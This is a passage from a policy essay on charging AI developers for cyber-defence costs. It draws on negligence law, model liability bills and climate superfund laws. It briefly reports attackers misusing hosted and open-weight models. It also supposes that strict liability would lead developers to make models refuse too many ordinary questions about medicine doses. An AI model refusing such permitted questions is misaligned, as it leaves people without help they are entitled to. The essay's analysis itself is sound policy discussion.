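Ramakrishnan doubts that negligence law is so narrow. American courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could say the same about releasing a model. He also found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict; developers say they took reasonable precautions. This answers Weil's point about the law, though a careful developer would still owe nothing under negligence.

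Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay all the costs it causes even though it receives only part of the benefits. A developer would then have good reason to make its model refuse too many questions about, for example, safe doses of a medicine. Weil would subsidize forms of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to refuse those particular questions.

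The objection is weaker against a fixed charge for general defence than against a liability rule for particular harms. If a developer paid a hospital fund the same amount regardless of its model's answers about medicines, the charge would give it no reason to make the model refuse such questions, but also no reason to make the answers safer.

Weil and Ramakrishnan worry about damage too large for any company to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, taking more care might save it from liability, so it has some reason to choose the safer release.

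Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses, in which a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose courts can collect at most $10 billion from a developer in any one case. If they expect 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can spread the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe across those cases. If they expect only ten, they can spread only $100 billion, and the developer has little reason to worry about anything larger. Developers would then pay for the risks they create as well as the harm they cause. But the damages would go to the victim of the near miss, so a hospital that patched its systems because of the risk would still have to pay for the patches itself.

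There are also legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the dynamite rule to people who merely sell dangerous things, such as guns, and the rule usually excludes activities in common use. Weil replies that training a frontier model is far from common because it takes enormous computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, and asks where courts would draw the line between a model that attacks a power grid, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. A legislature could settle these questions, but courts probably won't. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

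The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

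The bill's rule for dividing the cost only partly follows the polluter-pays principle. A victim could collect the whole sum from any developer in the chain that led to the model, and that developer could then recover money from the others in proportion to what each contributed. Dividing the cost by contribution follows the principle, but letting the victim collect everything from one developer goes beyond it, because that developer would also have to cover the shares of any others that have no money.

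The bill would also exempt the businesses and individuals that use a model, although other laws would still apply to them. Martin's rule instead holds the owner of an agent responsible. If an agent built on Anthropic's model but run by a bank disabled a power grid, Tsalidis would make Anthropic pay, while Martin would make the bank pay. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that cannot test or repair the model. That is a good reason to protect small firms but a weak one to protect a large bank with its own engineers. Anat Lior, another law professor in the Axios article, suggests a compromise in which developers often bear the main responsibility but hosts and deployers pay a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

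OpenAI has supported legislation that would do nearly the reverse. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill with similar thresholds would protect a developer from lawsuits if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A negligent developer could therefore leave victims to bear the cost of a catastrophe.

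Neither bill would fund ordinary defence. Tsalidis would let people sue after a catastrophe, but a hospital that avoids one by patching its network would have nothing to sue over. The volunteers who maintain curl would also receive nothing for their time. The model bill might help indirectly, because a developer that could owe billions after an attack on a hospital would have good reason to help pay for the hospital's defences beforehand.

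### Software makers, deployers and users

A hacker usually needs both a flaw in somebody's software and a tool to exploit it. According to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic did not create these flaws, so a frontier firm could reasonably argue that the browser's makers are polluters too.

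The software maker can say that its product was safe enough until AI arrived, and the AI firm can say that its model would be harmless if the software were secure. Counting only the increase in costs due to AI doesn't settle this, because the model and the insecure software both cause that increase. It is fairer to judge each party by what it could have expected when it acted. A company that sold ordinary business software in 2015 could reasonably assume that finding an obscure flaw would take an expert weeks. If it still assumes this in 2027, and sells software that a cheap model can break into in an hour, it has knowingly contributed to the costs.

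Under the strict version of the polluter-pays principle, volunteers who gave their software away would owe a share of the cost of their mistakes, which seems a bad result. The large companies that chose to build and sell products using that software, and saved money by not checking it, are better candidates to pay that share.

Climate ethics has a similar dispute about whether makers or users are responsible for emissions. When a Chinese factory makes a coat for someone in Norway, production-based accounting assigns the emissions to China and consumption-based accounting assigns them to Norway. The choice makes a large difference, since Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, cites an estimate that 23% of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels in 2004 came from making goods consumed in another country.

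Mittiga prefers to charge consumers. Factories emit to meet their demand, and most consumers choose the cheaper of two similar coats, which rewards dirty production. If only one factory cleaned up, it would lose business. Rich countries also shaped the trade rules that let companies move production abroad. AI developers could make a similar argument about customers who want cheap, powerful models that seldom refuse a request.

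But the harm from a model, unlike the emissions from a coat, depends mostly on what its user does. A nurse who uses a model to summarise notes does not make the hospital's network less safe. At most, the nurse's subscription helps pay for the next model. A charge on every user would therefore fall mainly on people with little connection to the harm, including many of the people who need defending.

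Mittiga concedes that nobody can separate the causal shares of producers and consumers. He proposes choosing the accounting method that is fairer, cuts emissions better and costs less. He considers consumption-based accounting fairer partly because consumption emissions follow wealth more closely. In his data for 119 countries, national income explains 76% of the variation in consumption emissions and 67% in production emissions. Nobody has shown that heavy users of AI are similarly rich. Developers also control the training and safeguards for all their customers, so charging developers is simpler and more likely to make models safer.

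If a country taxes only its own factories, production may move abroad, so Mittiga proposes a tariff on the emissions behind imported goods. A charge on AI use has a similar advantage because it could include foreign services sold in the country, though it would miss models that people download and run themselves. In an ideal market, the choice between charging developers and charging users matters less, because developers would pass some of the cost to their customers through higher prices.

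### Models that help defenders

AI models also help defenders. Claude Mythos, for example, found flaws in Firefox that the browser's makers can repair before criminals use them. Martin wrote in September 2026 that evidence of attackers using AI to damaging effect was "incredibly thin", and that some security teams were struggling with reports of flaws that hardly mattered. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* also reports a hopeful assessment by the director of a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. If AI makes everyone safer on balance, a developer may deny that it is a polluter.

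Whether an AI developer has caused harm depends on which costs one compares with those in a world without AI. For example, a hospital might spend 100 a year on security and lose 50 to attacks without AI, but spend 130 and lose 10 once everyone has AI. Its defence spending rises by 30, while its total cost falls from 150 to 140. Developers owe the hospital nothing if harm means being worse off overall, but they owe it 30 if every extra defence cost counts as harm.

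Weighing overall gains against losses makes more sense for a single hospital, since it would be strange for it to demand compensation for a change that left it better off. But one party's gain shouldn't cancel another's loss. A factory that poisons one town's water still owes that town compensation, even if it creates jobs in the next. Similarly, a bank with a large security team may gain a great deal from the same models that take up an unpaid programmer's every weekend. profserious explains in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, so those with few people to fix them are the most likely to lose.

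A developer should not get credit for help it sold at full price, because the defender has already paid for it. Free help counts, and so does careful timing. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave a powerful model to certain parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If this let a water company repair its systems before attackers had the same model, Anthropic added less to the company's costs than if it had released the model to everyone at once.

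The baseline could also be the models that already existed, which shows what a new release added. This works well for measuring one developer's contribution but poorly for measuring the total. If twenty releases each add a little danger, each developer can call its own addition trivial even though the hospital's bill has doubled. The full bill should be measured first, by comparison with a world without any of the models, and each developer's contribution second.

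### Shares of a general defence bill

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil contrasts AI with greenhouse gases because many AI harms should be traceable to a specific system. This is true of harms caused by a firm's own agent, and often of misuse of a closed model, since the developer can keep records of what customers ask. But the causes of a hospital's general defence spending are as diffuse as those of climate change, and there is no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide for measuring them.

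If emitter *i* has released an amount $e_i$, its share of the cause is

$$s_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

This works because a tonne from one chimney does as much damage as a tonne from another. It is unclear what should replace $e_i$ for an AI developer. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests computing power, which data centres already measure and bill for. Developers would need permits for large training runs, and the number would depend on how dangerous independent testers thought the model was. If two developers each used 100 units of computing power, and the testers gave one a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 2, the first would need 50 permits and the second 200.

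Christoph proposes this as a way to regulate training, not to divide the cost of defence, and admits that "Compute is not harm". The multiplier matters more than the computing power. A small developer can train a dangerous model cheaply by copying a larger model's answers, and once a model's weights have been copied, further copies cost almost nothing. Models also improve unevenly. The Spectator quotes the AI Security Institute's verdict that Mythos was "a step up over previous frontier models" in cybersecurity, but a model can improve greatly there without getting any better at biology.

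Thresholds make it harder to assign costs. Suppose that a hospital must spend 60 on a new network as soon as anyone can obtain a model that breaks into the old one unaided. Firm A releases such a model in January, and firms B and C follow in June. If each firm pays for what its release added at the time, A owes 60 and the others owe nothing. If each firm pays only for spending that the hospital would have avoided had that firm alone never released its model, nobody owes anything, because the other two would still have forced the hospital to spend the money. Both results are hard to accept. The first charges B and C nothing for giving criminals such a model, and the second leaves the hospital to pay a cost that the three firms plainly caused.

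Game theorists have a standard method for such cases, the Shapley value, which assigns each firm the average of what it adds across every order in which the firms could arrive. Three firms can arrive in six orders. Each comes first, and so adds the whole 60, in two of them, so each owes a third of 60, or 20. The method can also handle unequal roles. If an attack needs A's model to find a flaw and either B's or C's to exploit it, the danger begins only when A and one of the others have both arrived. A completes the combination in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so A owes 40 and B and C owe 10 each.

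The calculation's accuracy depends on knowing which abilities future attacks will need and which models have them. It also ignores timing, although A's model put the hospital in danger five months before the others did.

Climate change also has thresholds. Mittiga mentions the methane in frozen northern soil, which could escape suddenly and speed up the warming, and nobody can say whose emissions would release it. Emitters can still split the cost in proportion to the tonnes they emit, because the tonnes are alike. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court took a similar approach for women who could not prove which company had made the drug DES that their mothers took in pregnancy. It allowed them to recover damages from the makers in proportion to market share. That was reasonable because every company sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ much more,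 and a firm with half the market and strong safeguards may have contributed less to the harm than a small rival with none.

The polluter-pays principle can show that a developer owes something for general defence, but not exactly how much. A legislature could still set shares with a rough formula based on independent tests of a model's dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the number of people who can use it. A developer that pays 20 under this formula when its true share is 15 has a minor complaint, but the complaint would be serious if the formula were used to demand most of what the developer owns.

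## Charging some contributors while others go free

Even with a rough formula for each developer's share, a government cannot collect from everyone. In the earlier example, with a defence bill of 100, it could reach only two of five equal contributors, and the modest claim is that it may charge those two frontier firms 20 each although the other three pay nothing. The argument has three premises:

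1. Each contributor owes its own share of the cost.
2. What a contributor owes does not depend on whether the others pay.
3. Collecting some of the money is better than collecting none.

If all three are true, a government may collect from the contributors it can reach.

The second premise is plausible in ordinary life. If five friends eat dinner and three slip out before the bill arrives, the two who stayed can object to paying for the others, but they still owe for their own food. Frontier firms would still have grounds to complain. The government would be treating them worse than equally responsible rivals, they might lose customers to those rivals, and the government might have picked them only because they are rich and close at hand.

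### Unequal treatment

If a court jails one burglar for a year and frees an equally guilty accomplice, the year may be a fair sentence, but the difference in treatment is unjust. Joel Feinberg, in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), called this kind of injustice comparative. Jailing an innocent woman is different, because it wrongs her however the court treats everyone else. A frontier firm can make the comparative complaint while admitting that it owes 20, because three other developers also owe 20 and will pay nothing.

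Some accounts of fairness give this complaint a lot of weight. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. On this view, if several people have equal claims to a medicine, giving it to none of them is perfectly fair, though wasteful. If burdens work the same way, charging none of the five developers would be fairer between them than charging two.

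But the charge also affects hospitals and other defenders, who contributed nothing and so owe nothing. Without it they pay the whole 100, and with it they pay 60. The total gap between what each party pays and what it owes is 200 without the charge, because the defenders pay 100 too much and the developers 100 too little. With the charge the total is 120, and no party is further from what it owes than before. It is hard to see why the defenders' position shouldn't count, though someone who cared only about equality between developers would have to prefer no charge.

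The firms may still have a complaint against the government. A motorist caught speeding can't escape the fine by pointing at the cars that got away, but if the police stop only cars from out of town, the motorist has a real grievance. The usual remedy is to stop the local cars too. Courts sometimes throw out a charge when officials chose their targets for a bad enough reason, such as race, partly to discourage officials from doing it again. A developer could reasonably ask for its money back if the government had spared a rival for donating to the governing party, but not if it had spared the rival because it was bankrupt.

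### Whose models criminals use

A partial charge can achieve less when the exempt group is larger. If open-weight and foreign models accounted for 95 of the 100, the two frontier firms would owe 2.5 each, and the charge might not be worth collecting.

The evidence on malicious use of AI is poor. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' own security analyses for their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They report many documented cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious these are.

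Company reports name models, but mostly the company's own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The same month, Google's threat researchers described PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine and that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to write commands. The models could be identified because Anthropic could read its customer's requests and PROMPTSTEAL contained the instructions it sent to Qwen. Neither kind of evidence is available when a fraudster writes emails with a model downloaded to a laptop.

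Even apparent evidence that someone has misused a downloaded model can be misleading. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware it called PromptLock, which ran on one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the figures. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. Hosts notice 30 of the frauds committed with their models, and investigators identify the model in 2 of those committed with downloaded ones. Hosted models would then account for 30 of the 32 known cases, or 94%, although their true share is 50%. Hosts' reports also create a bias in the other direction, because hosts see only the misuse they catch, choose what to publish, and have commercial reasons not to dwell on their failures.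 Nobody can correct for either bias without knowing the detection rates.

The published reports of misuse don't establish whether frontier firms or open-weight models cause most of the problem. They would also be a bad basis for a charge, because the developer that looked hardest for criminals among its customers would get the largest bill, and every developer would learn to look less hard. Independent tests of what a model can do would not create this incentive.

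### How far open-weight models trail

Tests are also the better evidence on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since anyone can run them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025, it used a different method and estimated an average lag of about three months. Bengio and colleagues' early 2026 estimate of less than a year is compatible with both.

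Suppose the ability to break into a certain kind of hospital network stays dangerous for three years, and open-weight models acquire it three months after the first frontier model. Frontier firms would be the only suppliers for a twelfth of that time. The three-month lag is an average over general tests, and the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. Still, with a lag of months, the exempt developers are likely to be a large part of the problem, and a charge on frontier firms alone would leave much of the cost with defenders. This is a reason to expect less from the charge, but a frontier firm still owes for the harm it contributed to, even if other developers later add to it.

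### Arbitrary choice of payers

Charging some contributors and not others is arbitrary when the reason has nothing to do with what they owe or whether the government can collect from them. Leaving out a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country is not arbitrary, because the government could not collect from it.

Developers should not be exempt merely because they are foreign or publish open weights, though. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to American businesses has American revenue, and a government that can reach that revenue should charge the developer like any other. OpenAI could pay for the open-weight models it released in 2025 as easily as for its closed ones. Frontier firms could fairly object to a law that charged them for their closed models but exempted a solvent domestic publisher of equally dangerous open ones.

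Which contributors are out of reach also depends on which government is collecting. For most of the world's governments, the frontier firms themselves are foreign contributors who may go free. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can reach the company, but the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled.

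A legislature can avoid most of this trouble by writing the rule for every developer whose models pass a certain level of danger, then exempting those it cannot collect from. It might send nearly the same bills as it would under a law that named frontier firms, but it could give each exempt developer's rivals a reason for the exemption. Two American states have tried this with oil companies.

### How climate researchers traced emissions to producers

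In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), Richard Heede attributed 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane released between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. He used historical production records to estimate how much of each producer's coal, oil and gas people had burned rather than made into things like plastics. He then multiplied that amount by the emissions from each unit of fuel and added the emissions from making cement.

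Charging all the emitters in Heede's study would be difficult. Only 50 of the 90 were investor-owned companies. The rest were state-owned companies and governments, and accounted for about two thirds of the emissions he traced. A court in Albany will find it much harder to collect from Saudi Arabia's national oil company than from Chevron. Another 37% of total emissions didn't come from any of the 90.

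The New York State Senate nonetheless put into its bill a finding that research can determine "with great accuracy" the share of greenhouse gases that specific companies released. Vermont's law relies on the Carbon Majors database, which grew out of Heede's work. According to Good Morning America, the database covers production data from 122 of the world's largest producers.

### The Vermont and New York laws

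In 2024, Vermont and New York passed climate superfund laws to make oil, gas and coal producers pay for adaptation, such as bigger storm drains, flood defences and cooling in schools. The laws are named after the federal Superfund programme, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. The terms below come from New York State's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 76-0101* and *The climate change adaptation cost recovery program*, and from the Vermont Legislature's *Definitions* and *Liability of responsible parties*.

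| | New York | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Years that count | 2000–2024 | 1995–2024 |
| Threshold | More than 1 billion metric tons | More than 1 billion metric tons |
| Sum sought | $75 billion | Whatever the state treasurer calculates emissions have cost Vermont |
| Fault required | No | No |
| A company's share | Its tons above the first billion, divided by the same excess for all liable companies | Its share of emissions, divided by the total of such shares |
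| Foreign producers | Liable if they have sufficient contacts with the state | Liable if they have sufficient connection with the state; foreign nations can count |

New York's formula is the more exact. If $E_i$ is company *i*'s emissions, $T$ is the threshold of one billion tons, and $R$ is the set of liable companies, then company *i* owes

$$D_i = \$75\text{ billion} \times \frac{E_i - T}{\sum_{j \in R}(E_j - T)}$$

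Suppose only three companies pass the 1-billion-ton threshold, with 7, 4 and 2 billion tons. They exceed it by 6, 3 and 1 billion tons, so they owe $45 billion, $22.5 billion and $7.5 billion of the $75 billion total. Because the threshold is subtracted, a company just above it pays very little, which weakens the complaint that it is unfair for a company just below it to pay nothing.

If the middle company is foreign and has too little contact with New York for the state to charge it, the total stays at $75 billion and the two remaining companies owe about $64.3 billion and $10.7 billion. The largest company's bill rises by $19 billion although it produced no more oil. New York is in effect making it pay part of another company's share. The claim that this is justified is the stronger one and needs a separate defence. Applied to the five AI developers, the same formula would charge the two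 frontier firms 50 each instead of 20.

New York could reply that it has asked for far less than the whole cost. NYPIRG's *Possible $75 Billion Tax on NYers at Stake* (2026), a release from the group that led the campaign for the law, cites an estimate that the state must spend $519 billion on adaptation and resilience. If the liable companies produced more than about a seventh of the emissions behind that need, $75 billion is less than their combined share. This seems likely but isn't certain, because some of the need comes from emissions before 2000 and some from weather that would have been bad anyway. Even so, a company whose bill goes up because the state can't charge a rival can fairly say the formula doesn't measure its own contribution.

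Vermont's law might avoid the problem, but it does not specify whose emissions count toward the total it divides by. If the total includes producers that the state can't charge, each liable company pays for its own share and Vermont's taxpayers cover the gap. If it includes only liable companies, Vermont's law has the same problem as New York's. An AI law would need to be clearer about this.

Vermont chose a sensible order for picking payers. *Act 122 Climate Damages Assessment Appropriations Request Explainer* (Iarrapino, 2025) describes how the state first lists the producers worldwide that passed a billion tons of emissions, then identifies which have enough connection to Vermont. Companies are listed because of their emissions and removed only for a legal reason, not out of favouritism.

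### The laws in court

New York never collected any money under its Climate Superfund Law. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes of the Northern District of New York ruled, in a challenge by 22 states and several industry groups, that federal law overrides the state's. Sannes followed a 2021 decision against New York City, which had sued oil companies for damages (Drugmand 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). The state argued that it was only recovering costs, but Sannes saw "very little daylight" between that and the city's lawsuit. She held that demanding payment based on worldwide emissions would in effect regulate them, which a state cannot do under the federal Clean Air Act.

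The Clean Air Act doesn't cover foreign producers' emissions, but according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* (2026), Judge Sannes held that any demand against these producers would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs.

A second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled against the law on 23 September, and it remained blocked in November (Jones, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*, 2026). The state has appealed against both rulings (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings*, 2026). A federal judge heard arguments in two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 and still had not decided them in September.

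The Supreme Court may settle much of this in a case about Boulder, Colorado, which has sued oil producers for damages in state court. A majority of the justices seemed sceptical of Boulder's position at the hearing on 5 October, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). But their decision may not settle whether the superfund laws stand, because Boulder brought an ordinary lawsuit rather than passing a statute as New York did, and because the justices also asked whether they had the power to hear the case.

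These rulings barely address whether it is fair to charge some contributors and not others. The companies argued before Judge Sannes that the law treated them unequally, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause, but the judge struck it down on other grounds and didn't rule on that claim. The question in New York was which level of government may impose such a charge. Congress could charge AI developers without facing that objection, but a state might face it, especially if it billed a Chinese developer. The state would then have to leave that developer out for legal reasons, however much the developer had contributed.

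### An AI superfund

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed copying Vermont's law for AI before New York's was signed. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) imagines a sharp rise in cyberattacks over five years. He argues that if a meaningful fraction of the attacks can be traced to advances in AI, the developers of the models should pay part of the public cost of recovery. He calls that condition "a big assumption". To the objection that only users are to blame, he replies that carmakers don't pay for bad driving but do pay for defective cars. In his view, developers who cannot make a model resistant to serious misuse shouldn't release it.

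Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect, because a few companies dominate the market. He counts 45 foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many purposes) from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some with more than 100 million monthly users. But a model's popularity and its developer's market share are poor guides to how much danger the model adds. His list of companies also went out of date quickly. Two years later it would have to include Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whereas the largest oil producers change slowly.

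Several steps of the climate formula have no counterpart in AI, starting with the calculation of the total cost. Vermont's treasurer must report by January 2027 what emissions have cost the state, and the calculation relies on attribution science, which uses models to estimate how much more likely emissions made a particular heatwave or flood (Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont's Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025)). A deputy treasurer told legislators that the method works well for heatwaves, but that much of the research on floods in Vermont's mountain valleys doesn't exist yet, according to VTDigger (2025). For AI, there is no established method at all. Estimating how many break-ins would have happened without AI means guessing what the criminals would have done instead, which is difficult because criminals adapt to the tools they have.

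AI also has no unit of contribution comparable to a ton of emissions, and no equivalent of the emissions factors that convert barrels of oil into tons. Without them, neither the numerator nor the denominator in New York's formula can be calculated, and no threshold can identify large contributors by how much they contributed. A threshold based on revenue or computing power would select companies by size instead.

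Production records are also missing, at least for open-weight models. Oil companies had to count their barrels to sell them. A website can count downloads of a model, but it can't track how many copies people make afterwards or what they do with them. So the formula would work worst for open-weight developers, the ones critics most want to include.

The other rules could transfer to AI quite easily. A legislature could choose a look-back period, make liability strict, and test each developer's connection with the state as Vermont does. Vermont and New York both treat companies under common control as one, and the same rule would stop an AI firm from escaping liability by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary. If a company liquidates or sells nearly all its assets, New York makes the whole unpaid balance due at once unless the buyer takes over the debt. This would help with AI start-ups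 that might not last. Vermont can reduce a refiner's bill if another company has already paid the state for extracting the same crude oil. A similar rule could stop a state from charging twice when one company trains a model and another adapts it.

These provisions all deal with collecting a debt whose size is already known. For AI, legislators would have to use judgement in place of the missing steps, and a rough charge is easier to defend if it is low. Under the modest claim, a firm should never pay more than its own share. If nobody knows whether that share is 10 or 30, charging 10 is much safer than charging 20.

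### Competitive disadvantage

Suppose a frontier firm's share is 20. It raises prices to pay this, and some of its customers leave for rivals that pay nothing. If it loses 15 in profit as a result, the charge has cost it 35. The firm may say this is more than it owes.

Part of the answer is that the firm had no right to all of that profit. Its old prices were low partly because hospitals were paying some of its costs. If a laundry stops emptying dirty water into the street and starts paying for a drain, it can't call the resulting loss of customers a further injustice.

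If a government charges one frontier firm for the harm it causes but exempts a rival, the rival keeps a hidden subsidy that helps it win customers. The OECD worried about this distortion when it first recommended the polluter pays principle, and the charged firm has good reason to object to its rival's exemption. The best remedy is to charge every developer that sells in the country, wherever it is based, much as Mittiga's tariff would charge imports for their emissions. Where that is impossible, as with models that people download for free, the government could lower the rate or phase it in. Dropping the charge altogether would treat the developers equally but leave hospitals to pay the whole bill again.

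Politicians often argue instead that a country harms itself if it lets foreign rivals overtake its AI firms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists costs to innovation and competitiveness among the real limitations of AI taxes. These costs may be a good reason to keep a charge small. But a government that does so for this reason is asking hospitals to subsidise the AI industry in the national interest. It could subsidise the industry more openly by paying for the hospitals' defences out of taxes.

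### Leakage

Economists call it leakage when a charge on some suppliers moves activity to suppliers who don't pay, as when factories move abroad to escape a tax on their emissions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a tax on electricity or water use, which might lead AI companies to shift their computing to places with lower taxes. Customers can also switch from a hosted model that is subject to a charge to an open-weight model that is exempt.

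Leakage can make a charge useless or even harmful as an incentive. Suppose a charge causes *s* risky uses of hosted models to stop and another *m* to move to uncharged models. If each risky use carries a danger of *r* on a hosted model and *u* on an uncharged one, the total danger changes by

$$m(u - r) - sr$$

If the charge stops 10 uses and moves 20 others to a model without monitoring, where each use is twice as dangerous (*r* = 1 and *u* = 2), the danger rises by 10. The uses that stop reduce it by 10, but the uses that move add 20 because those users have left the developers that could have caught them.

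Real criminals probably care less about price than this suggests. When a successful break-in costs a few tens of dollars, a charge that adds a dollar or two will not send many attackers elsewhere. Attackers are more likely to switch because a hosted model refuses to help them. Most customers who switch to save money will be honest and add little danger whichever model they use. But their switching takes revenue from the developers that monitor their customers, which could matter in the long run.

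The charged firm may still owe the money despite this. If two factories have polluted a river and the town can charge only one, that factory's customers might move to the other, leaving the river no cleaner. But the charged factory still caused half of last year's pollution, and the town still has last year's cleanup bill. Such leakage mainly undermines one of the purposes that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives for taxing AI, which is to correct harmful activity. As long as the tax raises money, it can still shift costs away from the people who now bear them.

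Leakage can matter to fairness indirectly, by undermining the premise that collecting some of the money is better than collecting none. The charge on the two frontier firms raises 40. If leakage adds 15 to the cost of defence, the defenders are still 25 better off, but if it adds 50, they are 10 worse off than with no charge. In that case the two firms would still owe 20 each, but the government would have a good reason not to collect it that way, just as a creditor may drop a lawsuit that would cost more than the debt.

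A government can reduce leakage by charging for past activity. New York's law counts emissions only through 2024, so an oil company cannot lower its bill by selling less oil now or moving its wells, and the charge does not raise the cost of producing the next barrel. An AI charge based on models already released would work the same way. It would not raise the cost of serving customers, so they would have little reason to switch developers. But it would also give developers little reason to behave better, since nothing they do now would change the bill.

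Vermont's lawyers used a version of this point when they told a judge that the state's climate superfund law raises revenue and does not regulate emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Sannes was unconvinced by New York's similar argument, and that view has some merit, because a company that has paid once for its past will expect to pay again and may plan its next release or its next move abroad with that in mind.

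## The beneficiary pays principle and who gains from frontier AI

Nobody can measure precisely how much each developer has contributed to the need for defence, and some developers are beyond a government's reach. The beneficiary pays principle seems to avoid both problems, because a government that applies it charges those who gain from AI rather than those who create the danger. Companies keep accounts of what they earn, and some of the gains from a foreign model go to domestic businesses, which the government can charge. But so many people gain from AI that the principle may leave most of the bill to others rather than the frontier firms.

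### Gaining from an injustice

On the narrow version of the principle, people can owe something because they gained from an injustice that somebody else committed. Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), imagines four farmers on an island who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One works hard and grows 700, while the others grow only what they need. Then one of those three secretly diverts a river towards her own field. She gets the engineering wrong, which ruins her crop and an innocent neighbour's but doubles the other farmer's harvest to 400. The culprit dies, and the neighbour will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker has more to spare, but Butt thinks the farmer whose harvest doubled should provide the food, because her extra 200 kilos came from the act that ruined the neighbour.

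Barry and Kirby, in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (2017), collect several reasons why people who benefit from an injustice might owe its victims. One is that the gain resembles a mistaken bank payment, which the recipient has to return despite having done nothing wrong. Another is that keeping the gain can prolong the harm, since the victims need those resources to recover. Butt's reason is that a person who condemns an injustice but won't help undo it because she benefits from it doesn't really condemn it. If an enemy tampers with a will so that a stranger inherits the family estate, the stranger can hardly claim to condemn the tampering while keeping the estate.

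The philosopher Robert Fullinwider disagrees, and gives the example of a neighbour who has paid builders to resurface his driveway. An enemy switches a note, so they resurface someone else's instead. Fullinwider thinks the owner of that driveway owes the neighbour nothing, because he never asked for the work. Butt replies that the example seems convincing only because the owner appears to have only two options, paying everything or paying nothing. Suppose the work cost £500 and the owner would gladly have paid £200 for it. He can hand over £200 and be no worse off, whereas a bill for £500 would make him a victim too. This is the reason for capping what beneficiaries owe at the amount they gained.

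Butt also thinks that wrongdoers should normally pay first, and that beneficiaries owe something only when the wrongdoers can't or won't pay. He is less sure about cases where a minor wrong transfers a fortune from one innocent person to another. Even a wrongdoer who can pay perhaps shouldn't have to cover the whole loss while the beneficiary keeps the money.

### Gaining from a harmful activity

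Selling an AI model is not obviously unjust, and climate philosophers have the same difficulty with driving a car. Lukas Meyer and Dominic Roser point out that emitting is wrong only when people do it to excess. Page therefore defended a broader version of the beneficiary-pays principle in 2012, which applies even if the emitters were blameless. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, quotes Page's explanation that the duty arises "solely because the disadvantages and benefits share common origins".

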